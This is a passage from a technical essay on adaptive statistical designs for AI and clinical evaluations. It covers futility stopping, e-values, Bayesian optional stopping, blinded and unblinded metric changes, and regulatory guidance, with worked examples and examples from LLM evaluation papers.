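A team can also stop because success has become very unlikely. Suppose it wants to know whether A is good enough to replace B, and A has won 22 disputed tasks and lost 30 by the halfway point. To reach 64 to 41, A would have to win 42 of the remaining 53. Even if A's true lead over all such tasks were six points, it would have less than a 2% chance of doing so. The team can state in its protocol that it will stop whenever this chance, called conditional power, falls below a set value such as 10%.

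Stopping for futility can't produce a false positive, but it reduces power because it ends a few studies that would have recovered and detected a real effect. Some designs also relax the threshold for success slightly, since a futility rule ends some studies that would have gone on to a false positive. The team must then obey the futility rule, because continuing would push the false positive rate above its limit. Designers can use a spending function for futility, as they can for success. *An adaptive two-arm clinical trial using early endpoints to inform decision making* describes one for a trial of an implant for torn shoulder tendons. In simulations with one, two or three early looks, the false positive rate stayed at about 2.5%, and trials stopped for futility as often as planned.

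For an AI evaluation, the saving is mostly money and time. The team should still publish the abandoned comparison.

### E-values as a fair bet

Planned looks at the results protect a team only if it keeps to the plan. With an *e-value*, the team can look after every task and stop at any time. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, and it is easiest to understand as the winnings from a fair bet.

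Start with one unit of play money and stake 40% of the current total on A each time the models disagree. If A wins the task, the money is multiplied by 1.4. If A loses, it is multiplied by 0.6. When the models are equally good, A wins half the time, and the average multiplier is

0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1

So nobody can expect to profit from betting on A unless A really is better. After 12 wins and two losses, the total is

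1.4¹² × 0.6² = 56.7 × 0.36 = 20.4

At a significance level of 5%, the team may claim that A is better once the total reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which it has just passed here. Nine wins in a row would also be enough, giving a total of 20.7.

The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*. If Eₜ is the total after t bets and the models are equally good, then

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/alpha at any time t) ≤ alpha

To see why, suppose the bettor walks away on reaching 20. A fair game stays fair under any rule for leaving that uses only the results so far, so the average total on leaving is at most 1. If the bettor reaches 20 with probability p, that average is at least 20p, so p can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. This limit holds whether the team stopped because the budget ran out, because a deadline arrived or because it liked the result.

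The bet guards only against false claims that A is better. To be able to claim that either model is better, the team can bet half a unit on each, and one of the halves then has to grow about fortyfold for the total to reach 20. The tasks also have to be run in random order. If the team ran all the database tasks first and A was good at databases, the total could pass 20 even though the models were equally good overall.

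The result also depends on the size of the stake. A 40% stake makes money grow fastest if A's true win rate on disputed tasks is 70%, and it loses money in the long run if that rate is below about 60%. In the full comparison, A won 60 of the 105 disputed tasks (57%), and the bet would have ended at 0.06. The best stake in hindsight was 14%, which would have ended at 2.9, still far below 20. The team must set each stake before it sees that task's result, but it can use the results of earlier tasks. It can also split its starting unit among several stakes and add up the totals, and the bet remains fair.

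Being free to stop at any time reduces power. A one-sided test planned for exactly 14 disputed tasks would have needed 11 wins for A, but the bet needs 12. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, measured this loss in a simulated school trial of a reading app, with up to 1,000 pupils per group and the results checked after every ten. When the app had no effect, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials, against 2.2% for an e-value. When the app raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the e-value had detected the effect in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, while a test planned for that number would have detected it in 52%. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-value had detected it in 92%.

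A team that knows it will look at the results five times therefore does better with an O'Brien-Fleming rule than with an e-value. The e-value is worth its disadvantages when nobody can say in advance how many looks there will be.

### Enlarging the sample after a look

A team may discover partway through that it planned too few tasks. Whether it can simply add more depends on what it has seen.

Suppose a team plans to use 460 shared tasks, enough to detect a five-point difference if the models disagree on 15% of them. After 200 tasks, a statistician does a blinded check and learns only that the models disagreed on 46, or 23%. At that rate, the study needs about 710 tasks by the same formula. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, regardless of how many there are, so the number of disagreements doesn't indicate which model is ahead. The team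 can therefore enlarge the study and still run the final test at the full 5% significance level.

Adding tasks after an unblinded look and testing again gives the team another chance at a false positive. Suppose the team finishes its 500 tasks, sees A ahead by 60 to 45 with a p-value of 17%, adds 250 tasks and tests again at 5%. A team that does this whenever its first result isn't significant has a false positive rate of nearly 8%. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard this practice as a legitimate way to increase power. The false positive rate can rise further if the team also chooses the number of extra tasks based on the lead it has seen, and the FDA warns about this case.

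An unblinded look is still possible if the protocol prepares for it. One method divides the study into two stages and fixes their weights in advance, say equally for two stages of 250 tasks. Each stage gives its own z-score, which is the lead divided by its standard error, and the final test uses

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

If the models are equally good, z₂ follows the standard bell curve whether the second stage has 250 tasks or 1,000. The team can therefore choose the size of the second stage after seeing z₁. If z₁ is 1.0 and a second stage of 500 tasks gives 1.9, the combined result is 2.05, which passes the usual line of 1.96. The method wastes some information, because those 500 tasks count for no more than the first 250.

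With an e-value, the team doesn't need such a device and can keep betting as new results come in. It can even multiply the e-value it has so far by one from a later, independent study.

### Four methods for language models

Researchers have begun to build these ideas into tools for evaluating LLMs. The simplest case is to measure one model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, run a separate bet against every possible accuracy and discard a value when the bet against it reaches 1/alpha. The remaining values form a *confidence sequence*. With 95% confidence, this range contains the true accuracy throughout the evaluation, so the evaluator can stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

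Hsu and Shekhar also tried to use fewer questions by choosing which ones to ask. They used the records of earlier models to predict which questions the new model would get right, and used those predictions to choose the next question. On synthetic data, no selection method was best throughout, and picking questions at random was often competitive. One reason is that a method that seldom picks certain questions has to place smaller bets to keep the game fair. Another is that the predictions were less useful for models that differed from earlier ones, and these new kinds of models are often the ones evaluators most want to test.

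*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports much larger savings with optstop, a Bayesian tool developed at the UK AI Security Institute. By default, the tool stops when the 97% credible interval, the range that contains the score with 97% probability according to the statistical model, is narrower than a chosen width, which was five percentage points in the experiments. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The resulting scores differed from those based on all the attempts by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most, on a 100-point scale. However, the plans called for ten attempts at every question, and the savings would be smaller with fewer planned attempts per question.

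Stopping on precision is safer than stopping on significance, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on a particular model pulling ahead. It still requires intervals that contain the truth about as often as they are supposed to. In a simulation of Pilditch's statistical model for right-or-wrong answers, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the truth only about 80% of the time. He attributes the gap to limited data, not to a flaw in the model. Rare successes are another problem, because a run of failures makes the estimate look precise long before it rules out a dangerous ability that shows up once in 500 attempts. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. None of the nine settings was extreme enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

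Leaderboards compare many models and have no natural end. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models repeatedly on the same benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in nine of 20 cases, always among three closely matched models. Their method keeps two bets for each pair of models, one for each direction, and applies a version of Holm's correction to all the bets after every complete run. A pair stays unresolved until one of its bets is large enough. The chance of publishing any false ordering, over all pairs and all updates, is at most 5%.

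After two runs of GSM8K, Gao and colleagues' method had settled 41 of the 45 pairs. That is two thirds fewer runs than the fastest alternative with the same guarantee, which needed six, or about 79,000 queries. However, that alternative was a variant of the same method with a cruder allowance for noise. The method's bets have to account for the average over the whole benchmark, because two models can have equal averages even when each is better on some questions. In simulations of such benchmarks, a method that bet question by question produced too many false orderings. The guarantee covers only the questions in the benchmark and requires independent runs, so it can fail if a provider stores and reuses answers.

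In an audit, the tester looks for weaknesses and chooses each case based on the last. Ordinary tests can't handle this because the cases are far from a random sample. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) sets up bets against two opposing claims. The first is that the system meets a minimum score in every sizeable group of cases, which in the experiments meant every group making up at least 5% of the total. The system fails if the bet against this claim reaches 1/alpha. The second is that the auditor's search will find a failing group within a budget of m cases. The system passes if the bet against that claim reaches 1/alpha. The paper compares the pair to the success and futility boundaries in a trial. It also proves that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget is used up.

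The method was applied to a program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An auditor that learned from each answer increasingly sampled the categories with low agreement and detected the failure sooner than auditors with a fixed sampling plan.

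The headline result is a conclusion from as few as 20 cases, but in the semi-synthetic experiment, the researchers had told the auditor who decided after 15 to 25 cases where the failure was. Auditors with weak search strategies often passed systems that had a failing group. Such a pass correctly describes the result of that search, but a developer could easily present it as proof that the system is robust.

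### The dispute over Bayesian stopping

Pilditch justifies early stopping with a principle that many statisticians reject. The total in the betting example helps show what they disagree about. The multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 are 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, so the total of 20.4 also means that the 14 results are 20.4 times as probable if A wins 70% of disputed tasks as they are if the models are equally good. *Early Stopping* describes a sequential test that Abraham Wald built on such ratios in the 1940s. Bayesians call the ratio a *Bayes factor* and use it to update their opinion. Someone who gave the two hypotheses even odds beforehand would now give odds of 20.4 to 1 in favour of the first, a probability of about 95%.

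The calculation is the same whether the team planned 14 disputed tasks or stopped when it liked the results. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains that the stopping rule contributes the same factor to the probability of the data under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the ratio. The paper concludes that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if researchers judge the result by the Bayes factor. This is the Stopping Rule Principle that Pilditch appeals to.

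*Do we need to adjust for interim analyses* accepts that Bayesian estimates need no correction for repeated looks, but warns that decisions based on those estimates can be as prone to false positives as ordinary tests. Suppose a team starts with a flat prior, which treats a wide range of differences as equally likely, and declares a winner once it is 97.5% sure which model is better. With plenty of data, this is almost the same as requiring a p-value below 0.05. If the models are equally good and the team looks ten times, it will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time.

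The same paper found an inflated false positive rate in its own simulations and suggested that trials might move away from controlling that rate altogether. *Statistical significance and its critics* objects that the errors would still occur and the published probability would not reveal them.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. The false positive rate describes only comparisons between equal models, while Bayesians want to know what fraction of the claims made at given odds are right. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated a well-known simulation by Jeffrey Rouder that supports the Bayesian side. They generated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect drawn at random from the prior. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that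 ended at any given odds, the ratio of real effects to null effects matched those odds.

They then changed only the size of the real effects in a common Bayesian test, giving every real effect the same plausible size instead of drawing it from the prior. The odds were slightly off with a fixed number of observations but badly off with optional stopping, where experiments that stopped early showed odds that were too high on average. The Bayesian guarantee therefore depends on the prior describing the world reasonably well, and early stopping makes a poor prior more harmful.

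Few people believe the priors they use. Under one standard prior for testing whether a coin is fair, a coin that almost always lands the same way is about ten times as likely as a nearly fair one. De Heide and Grünwald found several Bayesians who were willing to use this prior and offered them a bet that is favourable under it, but most declined. Some other default priors depend on the planned sample, so a team that stops early has to decide which plan its prior should reflect.

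A high enough threshold can satisfy both sides. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, a team that stops when the Bayes factor reaches 1/alpha has a false positive rate of at most alpha. Patra and Jha explain that this works when the hypothesis of no effect specifies the probabilities completely and the prior doesn't change with the sample size. The coin toss for disputed tasks meets the first condition. The guarantee can fail for other hypotheses and some popular priors. A team that stops at a Bayes factor of 3, which corresponds to 75% certainty from even odds, could find a false difference in up to a third of comparisons between equal models.

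Regulators still expect researchers who use Bayesian methods to show their error rates. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that the FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 calls for explicit criteria for success, a justified prior and an advance evaluation of how the design performs, often by simulation. An AI team can do such an evaluation in an afternoon by running its stopping rule on 10,000 simulated pairs of equally good models, counting how often the rule declares a winner, and putting that number in the protocol.

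## Changing the headline metric at an interim point

Sometimes the problem is the metric itself, which stays the same when a team stops early or adds tasks. Suppose 400 people attempt a twelve-step technical task, half with an AI system and half without. The headline metric is full completion, the share of people who finish all twelve steps. The team also records how many steps each person completes. After the first 200 people, it considers switching the headline metric to the number of steps completed.

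### Three grounds for a change

The team might have seen only **pooled results**. For example, only 11 of the first 200 participants finished, and nobody on the team knows how many of those 11 had the AI. Full completion is too rare to show much about the AI's effect, whichever group is ahead.

The evaluation team might have seen comparative results showing that the two groups finish about equally often, but that people with the AI complete more steps. Switching from completion rate to steps completed would then replace a metric that shows little difference with one that favours the AI.

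The reason might also be an outside event. For example, another laboratory might show that anyone can buy the product of the last three steps, so finishing all twelve no longer matters much.

A change of metric always needs a statistical correction if it was based on comparative results, but usually doesn't if it was based on pooled results. If an outside event prompted the change, the need for a correction depends on whether the team has already tested the old metric. A team that has seen the comparison can nearly always find a respectable pooled or outside reason to switch, so what the people who decided had seen by then matters more than the reason they gave.

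### A rule for pooled results

The protocol for this trial could contain the following rule:

1. When 200 people have finished or given up, a statistician outside the team receives their results without group labels.
2. The statistician counts those who completed all twelve steps. Anyone who dropped out counts as not completing.
3. If the count is below 20 (10%), the headline metric becomes the number of steps completed. Otherwise it remains full completion.
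4. The statistician tells the team which metric applies and nothing else.
5. The team tests that metric once, on all 400 people, at the 5% level. The other metric can't support the main claim.

Switching the headline metric from full completion to the number of steps completed can make a trial useful when the team would otherwise learn very little from it. If the AI raises the full completion rate from 3% to 6%, a trial of this size has only about a 30% chance of detecting the increase. If the AI also raises the number of steps completed by 0.3 standard deviations, the trial has about an 85% chance of detecting that.

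Two hundred people are enough for the rule to work as intended. If the true pooled rate is 5%, the headline metric almost always changes, and if it is 15%, the metric changes about 2% of the time. At exactly 10%, it changes about half the time, which does little harm because either metric is tolerable at that rate.

Changing the headline metric also changes the claim that the result supports. An AI that gets people from step four to step six of a task has not helped them finish it, so the protocol needs a separate sentence for each metric stating the claim it would support.

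### Why a blinded choice can leave the test valid

The rule allows two metrics but, on one strong assumption, gives the team only one chance of a false positive. The argument goes as follows:

1. The team assigned people to the groups at random.
2. The AI affects no outcome. Everyone would have completed the same steps, in the same time, in either group.
3. The group labels are therefore independent of all the outcomes. Given what the 400 people did, every way of dealing out 200 "AI" labels was equally likely.
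4. The rule uses the outcomes but not the labels, so the choice of metric would have been the same however the labels had fallen.
5. In a *permutation test*, the team deals out the labels again in every possible way, or in thousands of random ways, and counts how often the gap on the chosen metric is at least as large as the real one. Since the real labels are one of many equally likely deals, their gap is among the largest 5% at most 5% of the time.

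For example, suppose nobody finishes in a trial with eight people, so the headline metric becomes steps completed. The four people with the AI complete 11, 10, 9 and 8 steps, and the other four complete 7, 6, 5 and 3. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight people "AI". Only two produce a gap this large between the groups, the actual labeling and the one with the groups swapped, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

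If the team had looked at the labels before choosing, step 4 would fail, because the team might have chosen the other metric if the labels had been assigned differently. The team could repair the test by repeating the whole choice of metric in every shuffle, but a significant result would then show only that the AI affects something, not which metric it affects.

### Where the argument weakens

Step 2 covers every outcome the rule uses, including those the team doesn't end up testing. Suppose the AI raises the full completion rate from 5% to 15% but leaves the average number of steps completed unchanged, because more of its users finish while others give up sooner. Pooled completion is then about 10%, so in roughly half of such trials the team tests the number of steps completed, where there is no real difference.

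In those trials, the pooled count gives a little information about the groups. Completions vary more in the AI group, so a low count suggests that this group, more than the other, completed fewer tasks than expected by chance. If completion and steps have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the chance of falsely claiming that the AI helps falls from 2.5% to about 2.1%, and the chance of falsely claiming that it hinders rises to about 2.9%. The total stays at about 5%, so a simple threshold on one pooled number does hardly any harm.

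More detailed pooled data are more likely to unblind the analysis. Suppose the AI makes people much faster, and the unlabelled file shows 100 people who took about 20 minutes and 100 who took about 50. A statistician can guess that the faster cluster had the AI, so comparing the steps completed in the two clusters is an unblinded look even without labels.

Even a pooled average can reveal how each group performed. If earlier studies firmly establish that 10% of people finish without help, a pooled rate of 25% implies about 40% in the AI group. File order can reveal who is in each group if the team gave even participant numbers to one group. The choice of metric may then depend on the group labels even when the AI has no effect. The safest rule therefore uses one number, leaves the statistician no discretion and names the columns the statistician may receive.

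FDA takes a position close to this argument in its *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* (2019), which is final, unlike the E20 draft. FDA advises that adequately pre-specified changes based on pooled data generally have "no effect or a limited effect" on the false positive rate. The exception is sample size changes in tests of non-inferiority and equivalence, which can raise the rate somewhat.

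The permutation argument helps explain the exception. In a safety test with a margin, the null hypothesis is that the AI has an effect at least as large as the margin. If that is true, the labels affect the outcomes, so step 2 fails. A team that wants to change the metric of a safety test after a blinded look should simulate the false positive rate at the margin.

When an evaluation compares two models on the same tasks, the team shuffles by swapping the two names within a task. This is valid if the models' results are interchangeable on every metric the rule uses, but the results of two different models almost never are. For example, A and B could have the same true solve rate while B earns more partial credit and costs twice as much. A threshold on pooled solved tasks is still a sensible rule, but the team also needs to estimate its error rate by simulation, with one metric equal between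 the models and the others different.

### Choosing between a combined metric and its main part

Many medical trials use a composite endpoint, which counts a patient if any of several bad events occurs. This gives more events to analyse, but if the treatment prevents only one kind, the others dilute the effect. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Gómez Melis and colleagues, 2022) gives a blinded rule for choosing between the composite and its most important component. The trial uses whichever needs the smaller sample according to the pooled data.

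The same choice could arise in a test of a safeguard for coding agents. The team randomly switches the safeguard on or off for each run and records whether the agent deletes files it should keep and whether it exposes a password. Deleting files is the more serious failure. The composite metric counts runs in which either failure occurs.

How much the composite adds depends on how often the two failures occur together, and teams rarely know this in advance. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂ and their correlation is ρ, the probability of at least one is

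p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) − ρ√[p₁p₂(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Suppose that without the safeguard, 20% of runs delete files and 10% expose a password. If the two failures are uncorrelated, 28% of runs have at least one of them, compared with 24.4% if their correlation is 0.3.

The statistician can estimate the correlation without group labels by counting the runs that show both failures. If the team assumes that the safeguard cuts the odds of deletion by 40% and the odds of exposure by 25%, about 16.5% of runs across both groups should show a deletion and 8.8% an exposure. About 6 runs in 400 would then show both failures if the two were uncorrelated, compared with about 19 if the correlation were 0.3.

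For 80% power, deletion alone needs about 450 runs per group. The composite needs about 420 if the failures are uncorrelated, which makes it the better choice, but about 480 if their correlation is 0.3, which favours deletion alone. After choosing, the statistician recalculates the sample size for the chosen metric, which can't be lower than the number of runs already completed.

In simulations, Bofill Roig and colleagues found that this design kept the false positive rate at its intended level and was at least as powerful as designs with a fixed endpoint. It reached the planned power even when the designers had misjudged the correlation. Bofill Roig and colleagues also allow the blinded choice to be made as late as the planned end of the trial. This is consistent with the permutation argument, which depends on what the statistician sees, not when.

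The rule still relies on the assumed effects, because unlabelled data can't replace them. If the safeguard does nothing about passwords, the statistician may choose a composite that hides its benefit, which lowers power without adding false positives. Reducing the sample size is also a poor reason to demote the failure people care about most, so both options have to be acceptable headline metrics before the trial starts.

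### Picking the leader halfway

An unblinded rule can use the observed effects to choose the metric. Suppose a trial has two candidate metrics, A and B, and the team wants to claim that the AI improves one of them. The team uses a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, which requires a z-score of at least 1.96. Halfway through the sample, the z-score is 0.4 on metric A and 1.5 on metric B. The team chooses B and drops A. In the second half, B's z-score is 1.6.

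The obvious calculation combines B's two halves with equal weights:

(1.5 + 1.6) / √2 = 2.19

This is above 1.96, but the first 1.5 was the better of two scores, which makes a false positive more likely. If the AI affects neither metric and the metrics are independent, a team that always picks the halfway leader and then tests it this way has a false positive rate of 4.5%. Picking the leader after the full sample would give 4.9%, so choosing at halfway helps very little. If the metrics have a correlation of 0.5, the halfway choice gives about 4.0%.

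The FDA gives a similar example in which a trial, halfway through, picks whichever patient population shows the larger effect and then reuses the same data in the final test. The false positive rate again exceeds 2.5%.

The remedy combines two methods. Under *closed testing*, the team may claim an effect on B only if it rejects every hypothesis under which B has no effect. Here there are two:

- The AI has no effect on B, whatever it does to A.
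- The AI has no effect on A or B.

The calculation that gave 2.19 tests the first hypothesis. It needs no correction for the choice of B, because a team that had always meant to test B would have calculated the same number. If the AI affects A but not B, this test alone limits the chance of a false claim about B to 2.5%.

The second hypothesis requires a joint test, and that test has to allow for the choice. A *combination test* does so by turning each half into a p-value and joining the two by a formula fixed in advance. In the first half, B's one-sided p-value is 0.0668. Since it is the smaller of two, the Bonferroni method doubles it to 0.1336, which corresponds to a z-score of 1.11. The second half needs no doubling, because only B was left and none of those results had influenced the choice. The combined score is

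(1.11 + 1.6) / √2 = 1.92

This is below 1.96, so the team can't claim an effect on B. If neither metric has an effect, a false claim about either one requires this joint test to give a false positive, so the chance of a false claim is again at most 2.5%.

Another possible formula is Fisher's product test, which multiplies the two p-values and rejects the null hypothesis if the product is below 0.0038. Here the product is 0.1336 × 0.0548 = 0.0073, so B fails this test too.

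The estimate can be biased even when the test passes. If two metrics are independent and neither has a real effect, the full-sample estimate for the metric that leads at the halfway point is about 0.4 standard errors too high on average. Using only the second half of the sample removes this bias but makes the estimate less precise.

### Whether the halfway choice is worth it

Suppose only B has a real effect, the two metrics are independent, and a team that had named B from the start would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The alternatives compare like this:

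| Method | False positive rate if nothing has an effect | Chance of detecting B's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name B in advance | 2.5% | 80% |
| Test both at the end, with Bonferroni | 2.5% | 71% |
| Pick the leader halfway, closed combination test | At most 2.5% | 68% |
| Pick the leader halfway, test only the second half | 2.5% | 47% |
| Pick the leader halfway, no correction | 4.5% | 76% |

Choosing the metric halfway protects against a bad guess, because a team that had named A could not have claimed B. But testing both metrics at the end protects slightly better and doesn't require anyone to see comparative results early.

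Choosing a metric halfway makes sense when dropping the other one saves time or money. If B is an automatic score and A needs two hours of an expert's time per case, stopping A halfway could free up resources for many more cases. The combination test also allows the team to enlarge the second half. When software can compute both metrics from stored outputs, the team has little reason to choose early.

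### Changing the plan with a remaining error budget

The joint test can also be expressed as a significance level for the second half alone. After the first half, the second-half z-score had to reach 1.66 for the combined score to reach 1.96. If there is no effect, that happens with probability 4.8%. Statisticians call this probability the *conditional error*, and the team may use it as the significance level for a new test on the remaining data. It is larger than the original 2.5% because the first half was mildly encouraging, and it would have been smaller after a discouraging first half. B's second-half p-value was 5.5%, just above the 4.8% threshold.

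The team can change the planned test if the new test's false positive rate, given the first half, stays within the budget. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains that the team has to describe the new test only for the interim result that occurred. The team can therefore make some unforeseen changes even after an unblinded look, as long as the original plan defines a budget.

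Such a change can raise the score that the new metric needs to pass. Suppose the protocol had listed A first and B second in a fixed order, with no plan to switch. After a first-half score of 0.4, A would need 2.37 in the second half to pass. The conditional error for the joint test is therefore only 0.9%, and if the team now moves B to the front, B also needs a second-half score of 2.37. It would have needed only 1.66 if the protocol had given both metrics a share of the first-stage test. So it is better to name the possible metrics beforehand, even though the mathematics permits a later change.

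### The same choice with e-values

The e-value for a single metric was the total from a fair bet. With two metrics, the team can put half its starting money on each. The average of the two totals is then an e-value for the hypothesis that neither metric has an effect, however the metrics are correlated. The weights need not be equal, but the team has to set them in advance.

One fair bet on a z-score pays exp(2z − 2). This is how many times more probable the score is if the true effect centres it on 2 than if there is no effect. After the first half, the bet on A is worth 0.30 and the bet on B is worth 2.72, so the average is 1.51. The team then moves all its money to B, as it may, because the second-half results are still unknown. A z-score of 1.6 pays 3.32, and the joint total becomes

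1.51 × 3.32 = 5.0

At the 2.5% level, a bet must reach 1/0.025 = 40 to support a claim. Closed testing applies as before, so the bet on B alone must also reach 40, but it stands at 9.0. Both bets are well below 40, whereas the combination test missed its threshold by only 0.04.

However, the team can continue. If it collects a third batch of the same size and B scores 2.04, that batch multiplies both totals by 8, to 40 and 72, and the team may claim an effect on B. The two-stage combination test doesn't allow this, because the first two halves have already used up the whole 2.5%.

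Brannath and Fischer proved that the two approaches are formally equivalent. A now stands for the conditional error after the first stage. The first e-value is A/alpha, and the second is 1/A if the final test rejects the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the first e-value is 0.048/0.025, or about 1.93. If B had passed, the second would have been about 20.7 and the product exactly 40. B failed, so the product is 0.

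Both factors average at most 1 when there is no effect, so they are e-values. Conversely, multiplying a running e-value total by alpha and capping the result at 1 gives a conditional error after every stage, for any number of stages.

A combination test is therefore an all-or-nothing bet. It uses the entire permitted error rate, which gives it more power at the planned end, but a near miss leaves no money to bet on further data. The exp(2z − 2) bet keeps some money after a disappointing batch. Brannath and Fischer describe power at the planned end and the ability to continue as complementary aims, since a test can't fully achieve one without giving up the other. They also show that some e-value tests don't use all of their permitted error rate, and that a chain of combination tests can improve them if the distribution of results when there is no effect is known.

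The equivalence also holds when a team chooses among metrics. The team can add up the conditional errors for each metric in an adaptive closed test, or take a weighted average of e-values, and it will reject the same hypotheses either way. Brannath and Fischer cite a proof that no general method of merging e-values beats averaging when nothing else is known about them. A team that knows how its metrics are correlated can sometimes use a more powerful test.

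Brannath and Fischer describe this as connecting two literatures, with no substantially new method. An evaluation team's practical choice depends mainly on whether more tasks may become available later.

### When the reason comes from outside

ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir, changed its primary endpoint during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025, *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*). The trial began recruiting in February 2020, when doctors knew little about the course of the disease. It randomized 1,062 hospital patients in ten countries, 541 to remdesivir and 521 to placebo. The original endpoint was each patient's condition on day 15, on an eight-point scale from "not hospitalised and no limitations" to death.

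Data from outside the trial then suggested that COVID-19 could last longer than the designers had expected. If many patients are still ill on day 15, a score taken that day can miss the benefit of a treatment that gets them home on day 18 instead of day 24. In early April, the investigators changed the endpoint to time to recovery, measured up to day 29, and kept the day-15 score as a key secondary outcome.

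The independent monitoring board reviewed the efficacy data after the change. The trial had planned this review as an interim analysis, but patients had joined so quickly that recruitment was already complete. The board recommended giving the results to the trial team, which then made them public. The results showed a significantly shorter recovery time with remdesivir, as did the final analysis.

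Several features make this change credible. The reason for it concerned the disease, not whether remdesivir worked. The trial was double-blind, so doctors and patients did not know who had received the drug. The efficacy review came after the change, and readers can still check the original endpoint.

A change made for an equally good outside reason can still need a correction if the team has already tested the old metric. Suppose a trial stops early if the old endpoint shows a clear benefit. When it does stop, chance has probably inflated the results on that endpoint and, if the two endpoints are correlated, on the new one too. An ordinary test of the new endpoint would then give too many false positives. Treating the new endpoint as if the team had tested it at every look would be too strict, because its results could not have stopped the trial.

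Yarahmadi and colleagues calculate a threshold between these extremes. How often a trial stops early depends on the real effect on the old endpoint, which is unknown. They therefore search for the effect that would make a false positive on the new endpoint most likely, and set the threshold to control the error rate even in that case.

They illustrate the method with simulated patients. The plan allowed five looks and up to 1,844 patients, at a one-sided level of 2.5%. The old endpoint was being well enough by day 15, and the new one was time to recovery. The table gives z-scores:

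| Look | Old endpoint: required | Old endpoint: observed | New endpoint: required | New endpoint: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 2.59 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.15 | 2.26 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 3.02 | 2.09 | 2.24 |

In this example, the trial stopped at the third look because the old endpoint had passed. The team adopted the new endpoint only afterwards. The new endpoint's score of 2.24 passed the adjusted threshold of 2.09, but it would have failed under the stricter treatment, which required about 2.4.

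The threshold depends on the correlation between the two test results, which was 0.715 here. Yarahmadi and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly resampling patients, keeping each patient's two outcomes together. In their simulations with normally distributed outcomes, estimating the correlation from the trial's own data still controlled the false positive rate.

The method works only if the trial has been recording the new endpoint all along. Evaluators of AI models will usually meet this condition, because they can rescore stored outputs on a metric devised after the outputs were collected. Rescoring also makes a supposedly outside reason easier to exploit, since a team can privately calculate the new metric before deciding that the outside evidence is persuasive.

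The method also assumes that the trial's own results had no influence on the decision. A dated memo can record the outside evidence, who decided, and what they had seen. The outside evidence may not be fully independent of the trial. If another laboratory has run models A and B on the same 500 tasks and found B ahead on partial credit, the same luck in task selection affects both its result and the trial's. Switching to partial credit on that evidence is close to switching after an unblinded look at the trial's results. Evidence that partial credit better predicts which repairs programmers accept would be a much safer reason to switch.

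### What regulators say about changing endpoints

In its 2019 guidance, FDA allows sponsors to choose a trial's primary endpoint based on comparative interim results. Sponsors might want to do this when the agency would accept any of several outcomes but they don't know which one the treatment improves most. They have to specify the selection rule in advance and use a statistical test that accounts for the selection. FDA also recommends that sponsors discuss such a design with the agency early, because the choice of endpoint involves clinical judgement.

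The E20 draft has no equivalent passage. Its chapter on types of adaptation covers early stopping, sample size, patient population, choice of treatment and allocation of patients to groups. The chapter presents these as common types, so it does not rule out endpoint selection, and the draft's general principles would still apply. When a trial uses an interim analysis to choose what it will estimate, FDA's edition requires every candidate to be fully pre-specified and clinically relevant. But it also lists selecting meaningful, sensitive endpoints as a task for the whole development programme, and says the trials that confirm a drug's benefit should have few adaptations. A sponsor reading it would probably conclude that the endpoint should be settled before such a trial begins.

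E20 does not cover a change like the one in ACTT-1, because the draft excludes changes based entirely on outside information. For completely unforeseen circumstances, the 2019 guidance gives only the general advice to discuss the change with the agency as soon as possible. Existing regional guidance remains valid until E20 is final, so the American position on endpoint selection has not yet changed.

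European regulators have been more hostile. *Recent innovations in adaptive trial designs* (Kaizer, Belli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines generally warns against changing the primary endpoint, because the endpoint defines what counts as a benefit to patients and interim results can't alter that. This objection remains even if the statistics are perfect, because a closed combination test can show that an AI system increases the number of steps people complete, but not that completing more steps is what matters.

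Kaizer and colleagues knew of no straightforward published trial that had used adaptive endpoint selection. They suggest that the regulators' warnings and the appearance of cherry-picking may have discouraged researchers. They cite a proposed design for rare diseases that uses an early cohort within the trial to inform the choice of endpoint while controlling the overall false positive rate. Evaluators who can easily obtain new tasks can instead choose the metric on one batch of tasks and test it on another.

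## AI studies whose plans changed while they ran

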